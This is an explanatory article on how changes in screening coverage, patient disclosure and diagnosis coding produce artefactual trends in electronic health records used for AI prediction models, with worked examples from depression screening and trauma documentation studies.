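# How Changes in Screening and Charting Create False Trends in Clinical Data Used for AI

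## What a clinical record measures and why its trends can mislead

An electronic health record is the digital file that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient. It holds notes, prescriptions, test results, questionnaires and diagnosis codes. The codes are standard labels for conditions, usually from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Clinicians keep these records to care for patients and, in many countries, to get paid. Researchers and health authorities reuse them to count how many people have a condition, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train models on them to predict who will fall ill.

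Such counts give the recorded prevalence of a condition, which is the share of patients whose records show it. True prevalence is the share of the population that has the condition, whether or not anyone recorded it. Recorded prevalence can rise while true prevalence stays the same, as probably happened in New Jersey. *To What Extent are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?* (Corredor-Waldron and Currie, 2023) found that teenagers' suicide-related hospital visits there rose after changes in screening advice and coding rules, while rates of self-harm and suicide stayed nearly flat. A recording change is any change in asking, disclosing, writing or coding that alters the record without a change in illness. The resulting trend is an artefact, a pattern produced by how people recorded the data rather than by what happened to patients.

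### From illness to code

A woman with depression enters the record as a case only if she goes to a clinic, she or someone there brings up her mood, she tells the truth, the clinician writes it down or an AI scribe (software that listens to the consultation) drafts the note, and someone turns the note into a code. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) follows the data further, from the practice's software into a research database, and lists 13 possible sources of bias. Verheij and colleagues drew the list from their own experience with such data, and they acknowledge that little is known about the size or direction of most of the biases.

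The first step is seeking care, for which England has unusually good figures. NatCen's *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey 2023/4* covers adults with and without treatment, so it does not depend on who visits a doctor. Among people with symptoms of a common mental health condition (chiefly depression and anxiety), the share in treatment rose from 24.4% in 2007 to 47.7% in 2023/4. Prevalence also rose, from 17.6% to 22.6%. Multiplying the two figures for each year gives the share of adults who both had symptoms and received treatment, which rose from about 4.3% to 10.8%. This estimate is rough, because the two series cover slightly different age ranges and treatment is only a stand-in for having a record. Even so, a count of treated patients would have risen to about two and a half times its 2007 level, while prevalence rose by a little more than a quarter. Some of the growth in treated patients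 reflects a real rise in illness, but more of it reflects changes in care-seeking and treatment.

Screening coverage is the share of eligible patients whom clinicians asked or tested, and screening yield is the share of those screened who screen positive. Coverage depends on money and guidelines as much as on medical judgement. Verheij and colleagues note that British payment rules encouraged a yearly blood pressure reading for the whole population, while Dutch rules encouraged one only for patients with certain chronic diseases, so an average over all patients would mean different things in the two countries. Coverage also depends on how comfortable clinicians are with asking. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* traces some of the bias in HIV clinics' records to clinicians' discomfort in asking patients about their social circumstances.

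Patients may withhold information even when asked for it. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 4,510 US adults online in two samples. Among those who had been depressed, 38% in the younger sample and 29% in the older one had at some point not told a clinician. For sexual assault, the figures were 29% and 42%. Not wanting the information in their medical record was a reason in more than half of these cases, so a change in who can read a record may change what goes into it. A condition can still be recorded when the patient doesn't mention it, because the doctor may already know about it. *Unrecognised depression among older people* found that in Norwegian general practice, only 31.6% of older patients with moderate depressive symptoms talked about them in the consultation, but their doctors already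 knew of the symptoms in 57.9% of cases.

Clinicians do not always record a condition they recognize. The meta-analysis *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (2009) pooled studies that compared general practitioners' (GPs') diagnoses with structured interviews. GPs correctly identified 47.3% of people with depression and recorded it in the notes of 33.6%.

The choice of code can reverse a trend. British GPs who enter a diagnosis of depression take on review duties under their payment scheme, and some enter a symptom such as "low mood" instead. Cybulski, Ashcroft and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal trends in annual incidence rates for psychiatric disorders and self-harm*, counted first records of depression among UK children and teenagers from 2003 to 2018. The yearly rate rose 2.4-fold when they included symptom codes but fell when they counted only diagnosis codes. They compared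 this with national surveys that assessed random samples of children, in which mental illness of any kind among 5- to 15-year-olds rose from 9.7% in 1999 to 11.2% in 2017. Cybulski and colleagues do not rule out a true increase, and the survey figures suggest a modest one, but its size could not have been determined from either code list alone.

Records are also incomplete outside psychiatry, although a laboratory result leaves less room for omission. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort that tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a need. Of those with blood values in the diabetes range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record, compared with 62% of those with values in the anaemia range. Most of these unrecorded participants later had the same test at their GP's. Within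 a year of a first abnormal result there, 81% of the diabetes group had a diagnosis or prescription, compared with 38% of the anaemia group. The two conditions therefore had very different chances of being recorded, even though a blood test can detect both equally plainly. Some of the gaps are reasonable, since a doctor may decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis.

### The arithmetic of recorded prevalence

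All these steps fold into two numbers. Let *s* be the chance that a true case enters the record as a case, and *f* the chance that a non-case does. With *p* for true prevalence and *R* for recorded prevalence,

R = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first term is the recorded true cases, and the second is the false entries. Epidemiologists call *s* the sensitivity of the record and 1 − *f* its specificity.

An invented example shows how far *R* can move by itself. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have a history of trauma, and this never changes. Of these patients, 70% disclose it if a clinician asks and 5% if nobody does. Clinicians code 80% of disclosures, and they never code a trauma history that did not happen, so *f* is zero. In the first year they ask 30% of patients:

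- s = (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05) × 0.80 = 0.196
- R = 0.20 × 0.196 = 3.9%

Later the clinic adopts routine screening and asks 80%:

- s = (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.05) × 0.80 = 0.456
- R = 0.20 × 0.456 = 9.1%

Recorded prevalence has more than doubled, even though nobody's history has changed. The later figure is closer to the true prevalence but still leaves out more than half the cases.

Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

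p = (R − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation. The estimator fails when *s* equals *f*, because the record then carries no information about who is ill. If it returns a prevalence below zero or above 100%, the assumed *s* and *f* cannot be right for that *R*. In the trauma example, it gives the correct prevalence of 20% in both years if each year has its own *s* (0.039/0.196 and 0.091/0.456). If the first year's *s* is used for both years, the later estimate is about 47%. The false trend is still a 2.3-fold rise, but it looks more alarming because the corrected figures are higher than the recorded ones.

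In practice, *s* can be very low. *Defining adolescent common mental disorders using electronic primary care data* (Cornish, John and colleagues, 2016) linked the GP records of 1,562 English 17- and 18-year-olds to a standard computerised interview they had all completed. Of these, 115 had depression according to the interview. Eight of the 115 had a current diagnosis code for depression, as did 6 of the other 1,447, so *s* was 7.0% and *f* was 0.4%. Recorded prevalence was 0.9%, compared with 7.4% by interview.

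Even though *f* is very small, 6 of the 14 recorded cases were not cases by the interview, because people without depression far outnumber people with it. Cornish and colleagues acknowledge that the interview, which serves as the reference, is not definitive. When they also counted symptom codes, recorded cases rose from 14 to 45, tripling the recorded prevalence among the same teenagers in the same months.

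Measuring *s* and *f* requires a check from outside the record, such as an interview given to people regardless of what their files contain. Few health systems pay for such a check even once, let alone every year. Borrowing values from elsewhere is risky because estimates differ. Cornish and colleagues counted diagnosis or symptom codes for anxiety and depression together and got an *s* of 15%, while *Case-finding for common mental disorders of anxiety and depression in primary care*, a Welsh study with a different questionnaire as its reference, found about 30%. *f* is not always small, either. In the 2009 meta-analysis, specificity was 81.3%, so the GPs wrongly judged nearly one in five people without depression to have it. That figure describes doctors' judgements, however, and doctors record only some of those as codes.

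Even a good validation may cover only part of the chain. *Identification of Postpartum Depression in Electronic Health Records* is a rare example of a check both before and after a change of coding system. In 2012–2014, diagnosis codes and prescriptions together caught 98.6% of the cases found by reading the full medical chart, and in 2017–2019 they caught 97.9%. These figures cover only the last step, from chart to code. A mother who told nobody is missing from both, so the check can't establish that *s* is constant and close to 1, or detect a change in asking or disclosing.

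Small validation samples can also make a corrected prevalence imprecise. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 5.3% had a positive rapid HIV test. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people. Where no validation data exist, they suggest running the formula over a range of plausible values and discarding combinations inconsistent with the observed *R*.

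### In what sense recording practice is a confounder

Changes in screening or coding distort a trend through measurement error that varies over time, because *s* and *f* differ from one year to another. This is often called confounding, but a confounder in the strict sense is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither affects the other. The two variables in a trend are calendar year and recorded prevalence, and a screening policy does not cause the year. Adding calendar year to a regression cannot fix the trend, since the change from year to year is what the analyst is trying to estimate. The analyst needs evidence about *s* and *f*, or at least about a component such as screening coverage.

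Confounding in the strict sense occurs when recording practice affects two recorded variables at once. Suppose two unrelated conditions each affect 20% of patients. Half the patients see their doctor often, and each condition they have has a 50% chance of being recorded. For the other half, the chance is 10%. Each condition then has a recorded prevalence of 6%. But among patients with the first condition recorded, 8.7% also have the second recorded, compared with 5.8% of everyone else. The second condition is recorded about 1.5 times as often in patients with a record of the first only because frequent visits make both conditions more likely to be recorded.

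Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Bias in EHR-Based Research on Clinical Exposures and Dementia*, looked for this in two large cohorts with linked records. People with a recorded urinary tract infection had 1.85 times the rate of later dementia diagnoses in the British cohort and 2.32 times in the American one. A benchmark cohort study, of the kind that tests for dementia on a fixed schedule, had found a ratio of 1.13. Kidney stones and forearm fractures, which have little plausible connection with dementia, were also associated with more dementia diagnoses. For most of the conditions, the excess peaked in the first year after the condition was diagnosed, when patients see doctors most. Extra contact probably doesn't explain all of the excess for urinary infections, which can cause temporary confusion that a doctor mistakes for dementia. Such a mistake would also be a recording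 error, but one that works through *f*.

Analysts can adjust for a shared cause of this sort, unlike a drifting *s*, if they can measure it. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* reports a much stronger link between asthma and diabetes in young adults' records than in health surveys. Patients with recorded diabetes also used more health care, and methods that accounted for this bias lowered the estimate towards the survey figure.

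### What a recording change does to a model

A predictive model learns from example patients, each of whom has features, the recorded items the model uses as input, and a label, the recorded outcome it learns to predict. If the label is a diagnosis code, the model learns to predict who gets the code. When Jeong and colleagues used models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with disease-range blood values than models trained on blood test results.

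Discrimination and calibration describe how well a model predicts its label. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk will have the outcome. Clinicians rely on calibration when they decide whom to test or treat, and *Beyond P-Values* (2026) lists changes in measurement practices among the things that can degrade it.

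At the trauma clinic, a model's calibration could worsen while its AUC stayed almost the same. A model fitted to the first year's records predicts an average risk of 3.9%. After routine screening begins, 9.1% of patients have the code, so the model's average prediction is less than half the recorded rate. If clinicians extended their questions evenly across all kinds of patients, the ranking, and therefore the AUC, would hardly change, and someone monitoring only the AUC would miss the problem. Retraining on the later records would restore calibration to the code, at 9.1%, but the average prediction would still be less than half of a true prevalence of 20%.

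Temporal validity is how far a model or finding from one period holds in a later one. What threatens it is dataset shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, distinguish three kinds, and a recording change can cause any of them:

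- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs. A new intake form that puts a depression score in every file causes one, if most files had no score before.
- **Prior probability shift** is a change in how common the outcome is. Wider screening causes one whenever the outcome is a diagnosis code.
- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. A completed depression questionnaire is a strong sign of a coming diagnosis while clinicians give it only to patients who worry them, and a weak one once every patient fills it in.

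One new form can do all three at once. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) call the process that determines which observations exist and when "clinical presence". They warn that a model can learn one hospital's testing habits and then fail where those habits differ.

Failures of this kind can be abrupt. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tracked a neural network trained to predict heart failure and stroke using data from patients seen through 2013. Its AUC fell gradually over the next two years, then dropped quickly between October and December 2015, as US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10.

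## Reconstructing who was screened and when

Screening usually leaves the clearest evidence of any step between illness and diagnosis code, because a completed questionnaire has a date and a score. Someone checking a trend in recorded depression can therefore start with a table with one row per clinic per year. Each row should give the number of patients eligible for screening, the number who completed it, the questionnaire used, the score that counted as positive, and what clinicians did after a positive result.

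Changing the questionnaire can substantially change the share of patients who screen positive, even if the patients themselves are the same. The most common questionnaire for depression in US primary care is the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9). Patients rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and adults who score 10 or more out of 27 usually count as positive. A two-item version, the PHQ-2, asks only about low mood and loss of interest. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades preventive care, reviewed the accuracy of both in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023). It reported that the PHQ-9 correctly classifies 85% of people with major depression and 85% of people without it. The PHQ-2, at a cut-off of 2, correctly classifies 91% of people with major depression but only 67% of people without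 it. In a clinic where 10% of patients have major depression, about 39% would screen positive on the PHQ-2 and 22% on the PHQ-9. If the clinic switched from the PHQ-2 to the PHQ-9, its positive results would fall by more than two fifths.

Much of the table can come from the patient record, where questionnaire fields hold the scores and visit records show who was eligible. The screening rules are usually kept elsewhere, in the clinic's screening protocol, the software team's log of when a form went live, and the definitions of the quality measures the clinic reports. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* notes that the National Quality Forum, a US standards body, recommends the PHQ-9 as a performance measure. A clinic may therefore adopt the PHQ-9 for reasons unrelated to any change in its patients.

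Staff know details about screening that none of these documents contain. *Team-Effectiveness Barriers and Solutions to Depression Screening within a Pediatric Hospital Network* (Bevens, Brookman-Frazee and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 37 employees of a Californian network that has screened 12- to 17-year-olds since 2016. Some staff replaced "down" or "depressed" with "sad" for younger patients. Parents sometimes hovered or answered for the child. One medical assistant entered "decline" or "not able" for some autistic patients, so "decline" in that record does not always mean the patient refused. Staff also had no system for finding out whether patients reached the services they were referred to.

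### Recommendation dates and dates of use

Published recommendations help explain why a clinic started screening. The main US ones for depression are:

- 1996: The USPSTF found too little evidence to recommend for or against routine questionnaires in primary care.
- May 2002: USPSTF's *Screening for Depression* (2002) recommended screening adults in practices that could ensure accurate diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. The panel found the evidence on children and adolescents insufficient.
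- March 2009: USPSTF's *Screening for Major Depressive Disorder in Children and Adolescents* (2009) recommended screening at ages 12 to 18 where systems for diagnosis, psychotherapy and follow-up existed.
- December 2009: USPSTF's *Depression in Adults* (2009) recommended screening non-pregnant adults where staff could support depression care, and advised against routine screening elsewhere.
- January 2016: USPSTF's *Screening for Depression in Adults* (2016) dropped the advice on selective screening and specifically included pregnant and postpartum women. A separate statement that year kept the recommendation for ages 12 to 18.
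- 2018: The American Academy of Pediatrics began to recommend yearly screening from age 12, according to Doan, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Preferences for Universal Routine Depression Screening for Adolescents in Primary Care*.
- October 2022: USPSTF's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022) repeated the recommendation for ages 12 to 18 and found the evidence on screening for suicide risk insufficient.
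- June 2023: The USPSTF reached the same two conclusions for adults.
- November 2026: The panel took up a draft on perinatal depression at its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025, as AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports.

Other bodies also issue guidelines, and Corredor-Waldron and Currie link some issued in 2011 to a rise in girls' hospital diagnoses in New Jersey. Dates are worth checking against the original documents. Bevens and colleagues, for example, date the USPSTF's first recommendation for adolescents to 2016, but it was issued in 2009.

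None of these dates shows when a particular clinic began asking. Doan and colleagues cite adolescent screening rates that ranged from 0% to 82% across health systems and were inconsistent over time. In a survey that the USPSTF cites, 76% of primary care physicians thought it important to talk to adolescents about mental health, but only 46% said they always asked. For adults, the USPSTF found no information on national screening rates. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia started screening 12-year-olds at the end of 2017, almost nine years after this was first recommended. An analyst testing for a break in a trend therefore needs the date when the clinic's own coverage changed, because the date of a recommendation will often fall in the wrong year.

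### Splitting a rise into coverage and yield

The Philadelphia hospital's primary care network has an unusually complete screening history. *Trends in Adolescent Depression and Suicide Risk Screening and Symptom Monitoring* (Jones, Penney and colleagues, 2025) analysed 406,192 routine check-ups (well-visits) of 161,030 patients aged 12 to 17 at 31 practices. Patients filled in a teenage version of the PHQ-9 electronically at check-in. A score of 11 or more counted as positive for depression, because some evidence favours that cut-off for adolescents. Patients counted as positive for suicide risk if they reported recent thoughts of death or self-harm, serious thoughts of suicide in the past month, or ever having attempted suicide.

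| Year | Well-visits | Coverage | Positive for depression | Positive for suicide risk | Depression positives per 1,000 well-visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50,749 | 82.1% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 46 |
| 2019 | 55,282 | 81.6% | 5.5% | 6.6% | 45 |
| 2020 | 51,007 | 80.0% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 51 |
| 2021 | 59,495 | 89.2% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 67 |
| 2022 | 58,802 | 94.9% | 6.2% | 7.8% | 59 |
| 2023 | 63,250 | 96.4% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 53 |
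| 2024 | 67,607 | 96.0% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 47 |

The last column is coverage multiplied by depression yield, treating the positive rates as shares of the patients screened. Coverage stayed near 80% for three years and then climbed to 96%. Jones and colleagues think that maturing routines, greater concern about young people's mental health during the pandemic, and the use of screening as a quality measure all contributed. The positive rates for depression and suicide risk both peaked in 2021. Suicide risk began and ended at 6.8%. Within that measure, recent thoughts of death or self-harm fell from 4.4% to 3.5%, while lifetime suicide attempts rose from 2.9% to 3.6%.

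The number of positive screens in any year is

positives = eligible visits × coverage × yield

so the change between two years is the product of the changes in the three factors:

| Period | Well-visits | Coverage | Yield | Positive depression screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | × 1.17 | × 1.09 | × 1.34 | × 1.71 |
| 2021 to 2024 | × 1.14 | × 1.08 | × 0.65 | × 0.80 |
| 2018 to 2024 | × 1.33 | × 1.17 | × 0.88 | × 1.36 |

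Positive screens rose by 36% over the whole period, from about 2,330 to 3,180. All of that rise came from more visits and wider coverage, since the share of screened teenagers with a positive result fell by an eighth.

The rise to 2021 is different, because yield was the largest factor. Wider coverage is unlikely to have raised the yield this much by reaching sicker teenagers. If the 82.1% whom the practices already reached in 2018 were no more depressed in 2021, almost 30% of the teenagers in the extra 7.1 percentage points of coverage would have to screen positive to account for the increase, about five times the usual rate. Yield had also started rising in 2020, when coverage was slightly down. The 2021 peak probably reflects real distress, though the pandemic may also have changed which families kept their check-ups.

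Wider coverage also cannot explain most of the later fall. Even if every teenager added after 2021 had screened negative, yield would have dropped only from 7.5% to 7.0%, but it dropped to 4.9%. So either fewer teenagers were depressed, or fewer of those who were depressed reported it when screened.

The analyst also has to know which result the clinic treats as positive. In Philadelphia, the software prompts the clinician to discuss any score of 5 or more and any sign of suicide risk. In 2018, 28.5% of screened patients scored at least 5, five times the share who reached the study's cutoff of 11. A count of prompts would therefore be much higher than the study's count of positives.

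A trend in diagnoses also depends on a fourth factor, the share of positive screens that clinicians turn into a diagnosis. The best evidence that screening affects diagnosis comes from seven randomized trials in USPSTF's 2002 review. Clinicians generally recognized two to three times as much depression when they received routine screening results as they did under usual care. Random assignment makes the two groups about equally ill, so the difference comes from the screening. However, treatment rates did not change significantly in four trials that only passed on the results. A clinic that starts screening might therefore record far more depression while its prescriptions and referrals stay about the same.

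In Philadelphia, repeat testing after a positive result also became more common. Among patients who screened positive for depression in 2018, 1.7% completed another questionnaire in primary care before their next well-visit, compared with 7.4% of those who screened positive in 2023. A count of positive questionnaires rather than patients will include some of this increase. Jones and colleagues did not measure referrals or follow-up visits without a questionnaire, so follow-up of any kind was probably more common than these percentages.

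Their data begin just after the network's largest policy change. Until the end of 2017, the practices screened for depression only at the age-16 visit, and they then switched to universal screening from age 12. A study of diagnoses from 2015 to 2024 would span that switch, and these figures cannot show how large its effect was.

### When the first people screened are sicker

Yield is a better guide than a raw count only if the screened patients are similar from year to year, and they often aren't while screening is expanding. *Prevalence and Trajectories of Perinatal Anxiety and Depression* (Solomonov, Kerchner and colleagues, 2025) covers 27,393 women who gave birth in the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system between December 2020 and February 2024. At first, clinicians chose whom to screen, most often women who came with mental health concerns. In March 2023, three of the eight obstetric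 clinics, which accounted for 35% of deliveries, made screening mandatory, using the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), a questionnaire for pregnant women and new mothers.

Solomonov and colleagues report that the share of women who completed the EPDS rose 14-fold after the change, from 1.0% to 14.2%. This is a rise in women screened, not in cases found. The number of women screened rose only 8.4-fold, from 274 to 2,304. The share rose faster because the total number of women fell, apparently from about 27,000 to 16,000. Coverage before the change was probably higher than 1.0%, because the data lack some paper forms. The later figure is still well below 35%, partly because the automated questionnaires had technical problems for the first six months.

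Among women who completed the EPDS, the share with a score of 10 or more fell from 29.9% to 23.0%. Multiplying coverage by yield shows that about 0.3% of all women had a recorded positive before the change and 3.3% after it, an 11-fold rise, but nothing in the study suggests that depression became 11 times as common.

The fall in yield does not show that depression became less common either. A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients, and its clinicians would single out 200 as worrying. If everyone filled in a questionnaire, 30% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800 would screen positive.

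| Who is screened | Coverage | Positives | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 200 worrying patients | 20% | 60 | 30% |
| All 1,000 patients | 100% | 100 | 10% |

Depression was equally common before and after the clinic moved to universal screening, but the number of positives rose by two thirds and the yield fell by two thirds. The 40 additional patients are also likely to have milder symptoms, since clinicians had not noticed anything worrying about them. Recorded cases would then seem to become less severe and recover more often, even if treatment stayed the same.

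Selection can also push yield up. In the New York data, the share of PHQ-9 scores in the positive range nearly doubled after March 2023, from 16.9% to 32.8%, while the share of positive EPDS scores in the same hospital system fell. Solomonov and colleagues describe both changes as results "after eliminating selection bias", but the mandate covered only the EPDS. One plausible explanation is that once the EPDS was routine, clinicians reserved the PHQ-9 for women they were already worried about.

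The number of screens per woman also affects the yield. Solomonov and colleagues counted a woman as positive if her highest score reached 10, and the new policy called for three screens, two in pregnancy and one after birth. Each extra screen gave a woman another chance to reach 10, which would have raised the later yield and hidden part of its fall. To avoid these problems, an analyst can count only each patient's first screen in a given period, compare only clinics whose coverage was stable, and separate routine screens from those that a clinician requested.

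### False positives

A positive screen is not a diagnosis. Suppose that 1,000 people fill in the PHQ-9 and that 10% of them have major depression. With sensitivity and specificity both at 85%, the results are:

- Of the 100 people with depression, 85 screen positive.
- Of the 900 people without it, 135 screen positive.
- In total, 220 people (22%) screen positive, and 85 of the 220 (39%) have depression.

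These accuracy figures match the current evidence, a meta-analysis that pooled individual patients' data from 47 studies with 11,234 participants and compared the PHQ-9, at a cut-off of 10, with semi-structured diagnostic interviews. The 95% confidence intervals were 79% to 89% for sensitivity and 82% to 87% for specificity. The share of positives that are true cases would be 33% with both values at the bottom of their ranges and 43% with both at the top. The assumed prevalence is also reasonable, since 10% of the 44,503 participants had major depression in the wider database described in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. Across that database's 100 studies, the best cut-off ranged from 3 to 18. Much of that spread may be chance, because half the studies had 28 or fewer cases, but it is a reason for caution about applying the pooled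 figures to a single clinic.

False positives make real changes in illness look smaller. If the prevalence of depression doubled from 10% to 20%, the share of people screening positive would rise only from 22% to 29%, because most of the original positives did not have depression. The share of positives who did have it would rise from 39% to 59%.

False positives from screening can also create a false rise in diagnoses. In the earlier trauma example, *f*, the chance that a non-case enters the record as a case, was zero. If clinicians code depression from a positive PHQ-9 alone, *f* is 15% of coverage, so it rises from 4.5% to 12% as coverage goes from 30% to 80%. Wider screening then adds false cases along with true ones. The USPSTF advises further assessment after every positive result, and clinics that follow this advice will have a much lower *f*. The table of clinics and years should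 therefore record whether a diagnosis required an interview.

Accuracy figures from one population may be inconsistent with the results in another. A specificity of 85% means that at least 15% of any screened group should test positive, even if nobody in it has depression. In Philadelphia, the share testing positive was never above 7.5%, so the Rogan-Gladen correction would give a negative prevalence. The 2022 USPSTF statement on adolescents cites a specificity of 94% for another teenage version of the questionnaire, from a single study. Even that implies at least 6% testing positive, compared with 4.9% in Philadelphia in 2024. The higher cut-off may explain part of the gap, and teenagers may answer less openly at a check-up than in a research study. Correcting the Philadelphia trend requires a validation study from a similar setting.

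### When the screening history is missing

A missing score can mean that nobody asked, that the patient refused, or that the answer is on paper, so an analyst should not treat every blank as an unscreened patient, and especially not as a negative result. If scores first appear at every clinic in the same month, the likely cause is new software, such as the current record system that NewYork-Presbyterian introduced in October 2020. If they appear at one clinic after another, a gradual roll-out is more likely. Old protocols, interviews with staff, and a random sample of charts from before and after the change can help identify the cause.

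If some patients were certainly not screened, the analyst can still put limits on what screening them would have found. Let *c* be coverage, *y* yield, and *u* the unknown share of unscreened patients who would have screened positive. If everyone had completed the questionnaire, the share positive would have been

c·y + (1 − c)·u

If *u* in Philadelphia was between zero and twice the yield, the share positive for depression would have been 4.6% to 6.6% in 2018, 6.7% to 8.3% in 2021, and 4.7% to 5.1% in 2024. The 2021 range is just above the 2018 range and well above the 2024 range, so there is still a peak under this assumption. The 2018 and 2024 ranges overlap, so the small fall between those years may be due to who was left out.

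The same calculation is no use when coverage is very low. For the New York women before March 2023, with 1.0% coverage and a yield of 29.9%, it gives a range of 0.3% to about 60%. A trend in perinatal depression based on these EPDS scores can't start before the mandate, and at the five clinics outside the pilot it has to start even later.

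## Allowing for stigma and disclosure: the case of trauma histories

A depression questionnaire leaves a date and a score in the record, but trauma histories often have neither. Harvey, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) reviewed the files of 300 people who entered an Australian drug and alcohol service in 2017 and found that only two mentioned a trauma questionnaire (*A retrospective chart review of trauma‐related documentation*). A history of abuse or assault usually enters the record through conversation. Someone has to ask, the patient has to tell, and the clinician has to write it down. If any of these steps fails, the history is missing from the record, and a later blood test can't recover it. Analysts therefore often can't calculate coverage and yield for trauma as they can for depression.

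### The three meanings of an empty field

An empty trauma field can mean that the patient said no, that nobody asked, or that the patient told someone who did not write it down. Many clinicians don't record a "no" either. Read, Harper and colleagues, in *Do adult mental health services identify child abuse and neglect?*, a review of 21 studies, describe two more Australian samples that separate the possible entries:

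| Files | Trauma recorded | "No" recorded | Nothing recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 drug and alcohol patients, any trauma (Harvey and colleagues) | 45.3% | 0.7% | 54.0% |
| 100 psychiatric patients, childhood sexual abuse | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| 100 female psychiatric inpatients, any trauma | 41% | 8% | 51% |

Most patients in the drug and alcohol service whose files recorded no trauma probably had a trauma history. Earlier studies found trauma in at least 80.7% of people entering this kind of treatment, which would be 242 of the 300 patients. Staff had recorded it for 136, so about 106 of the other 164 had an unrecorded history. A developer who coded every blank as "no trauma" would be wrong about nearly two thirds of those 164 patients.

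A recorded "no" may not be final either. Neill and Read (2021), in *Do mental health professionals in England know about and document clients’ traumas*, audited 400 records from outer London and found two patients who had denied adverse experiences to staff but whose later entries described some. Recorded denials are still useful because they show that someone asked. The share of files with a "yes" or "no" is a rough measure of how often staff asked, although it also includes patients who brought up the subject themselves.

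Patient files also fill up over time. In Harvey and colleagues' study, the odds that a file mentioned trauma rose by 8% with each contact, so ten extra contacts would roughly double them. A service that starts keeping patients for longer will record more trauma even if staff don't change how they ask about it. To avoid this, an analyst can count only what staff recorded within a fixed period after each patient arrived.

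### How much asking matters

Read and Fraser (1998), in *Abuse Histories of Psychiatric Inpatients*, studied a New Zealand psychiatric ward that had just introduced an admission form with a section on abuse. Staff were supposed to record negative answers and to give a reason if they did not ask. Across 100 consecutive admissions in early 1995, staff used the form for 53 patients and asked 17 of them about abuse, of whom 14 (82%) reported it. Of the 36 whom staff did not ask, three (8%) had abuse recorded anywhere in their files. Staff left the section blank for 30 of the 36, wrote "unknown" or a question mark for five, and gave a reason for only one, whom they considered "too psychotic".

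The form made no difference to how often abuse was recorded. Abuse appeared in the records of 17 of the 53 patients admitted with the form and, by subtraction, 15 of the 47 admitted without it, which is 32% of each group. An analyst who assumed that practice changed when the form was introduced would have the wrong date.

As an illustration, suppose the ward had gone from asking 32% of its patients to asking 70%, with the same disclosure rates:

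- Before: 0.32 × 82% + 0.68 × 8% = about 32%
- After: 0.70 × 82% + 0.30 × 8% = about 60%

Recorded abuse would nearly double with no change in what had happened to anyone. The calculation assumes that the patients staff asked resemble those they did not ask, which may be wrong. Staff asked 43% of women but 25% of men, and 23% of patients with schizophrenia but 39% of other patients, although neither difference was statistically significant in this small group. Staff may also have asked patients they already suspected had been abused. If only half of the newly asked patients disclosed abuse, the recorded rate would still rise to 48%, a large false increase. The 82% is also imprecise because it comes from 17 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 96%.

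### A policy, a training course and a rise in recorded abuse

In 2000, Auckland's district health board adopted a policy that routine mental health assessments should include questions about trauma. It then required staff to attend a one-day course on how to ask and respond. The course ran several times a year for nine years. In *Are mental health staff getting better at asking about abuse and neglect?*, Sampson and Read audited 250 randomly chosen files from four community centres, all opened after the policy began. They compared the results with those of *Identification of abuse histories in a community mental health centre*, a 1997 audit of 200 files at one of the four centres. Reading a file took 140 minutes on average.

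| Recorded history | All patients, 1997 → later | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood sexual abuse | 20.0% → 32.4% | 26.3% → 44.8% | 11.6% → 20.0% |
| Childhood physical abuse | 17.0% → 36.0% | 17.5% → 39.2% | 16.3% → 33.6% |
| Adult sexual assault | 7.5% → 14.4% | 8.8% → 25.6% | 5.8% → 3.2% |
| Adult physical assault | 19.5% → 24.4% | 25.4% → 41.6% | 11.6% → 7.2% |

The overall increases were all statistically significant except the one in adult physical assault. The 1997 audit did not cover emotional abuse or neglect. In the later files, staff had recorded childhood emotional abuse for 35.2% of patients, emotional neglect for 21.2% and physical neglect for 7.2%.

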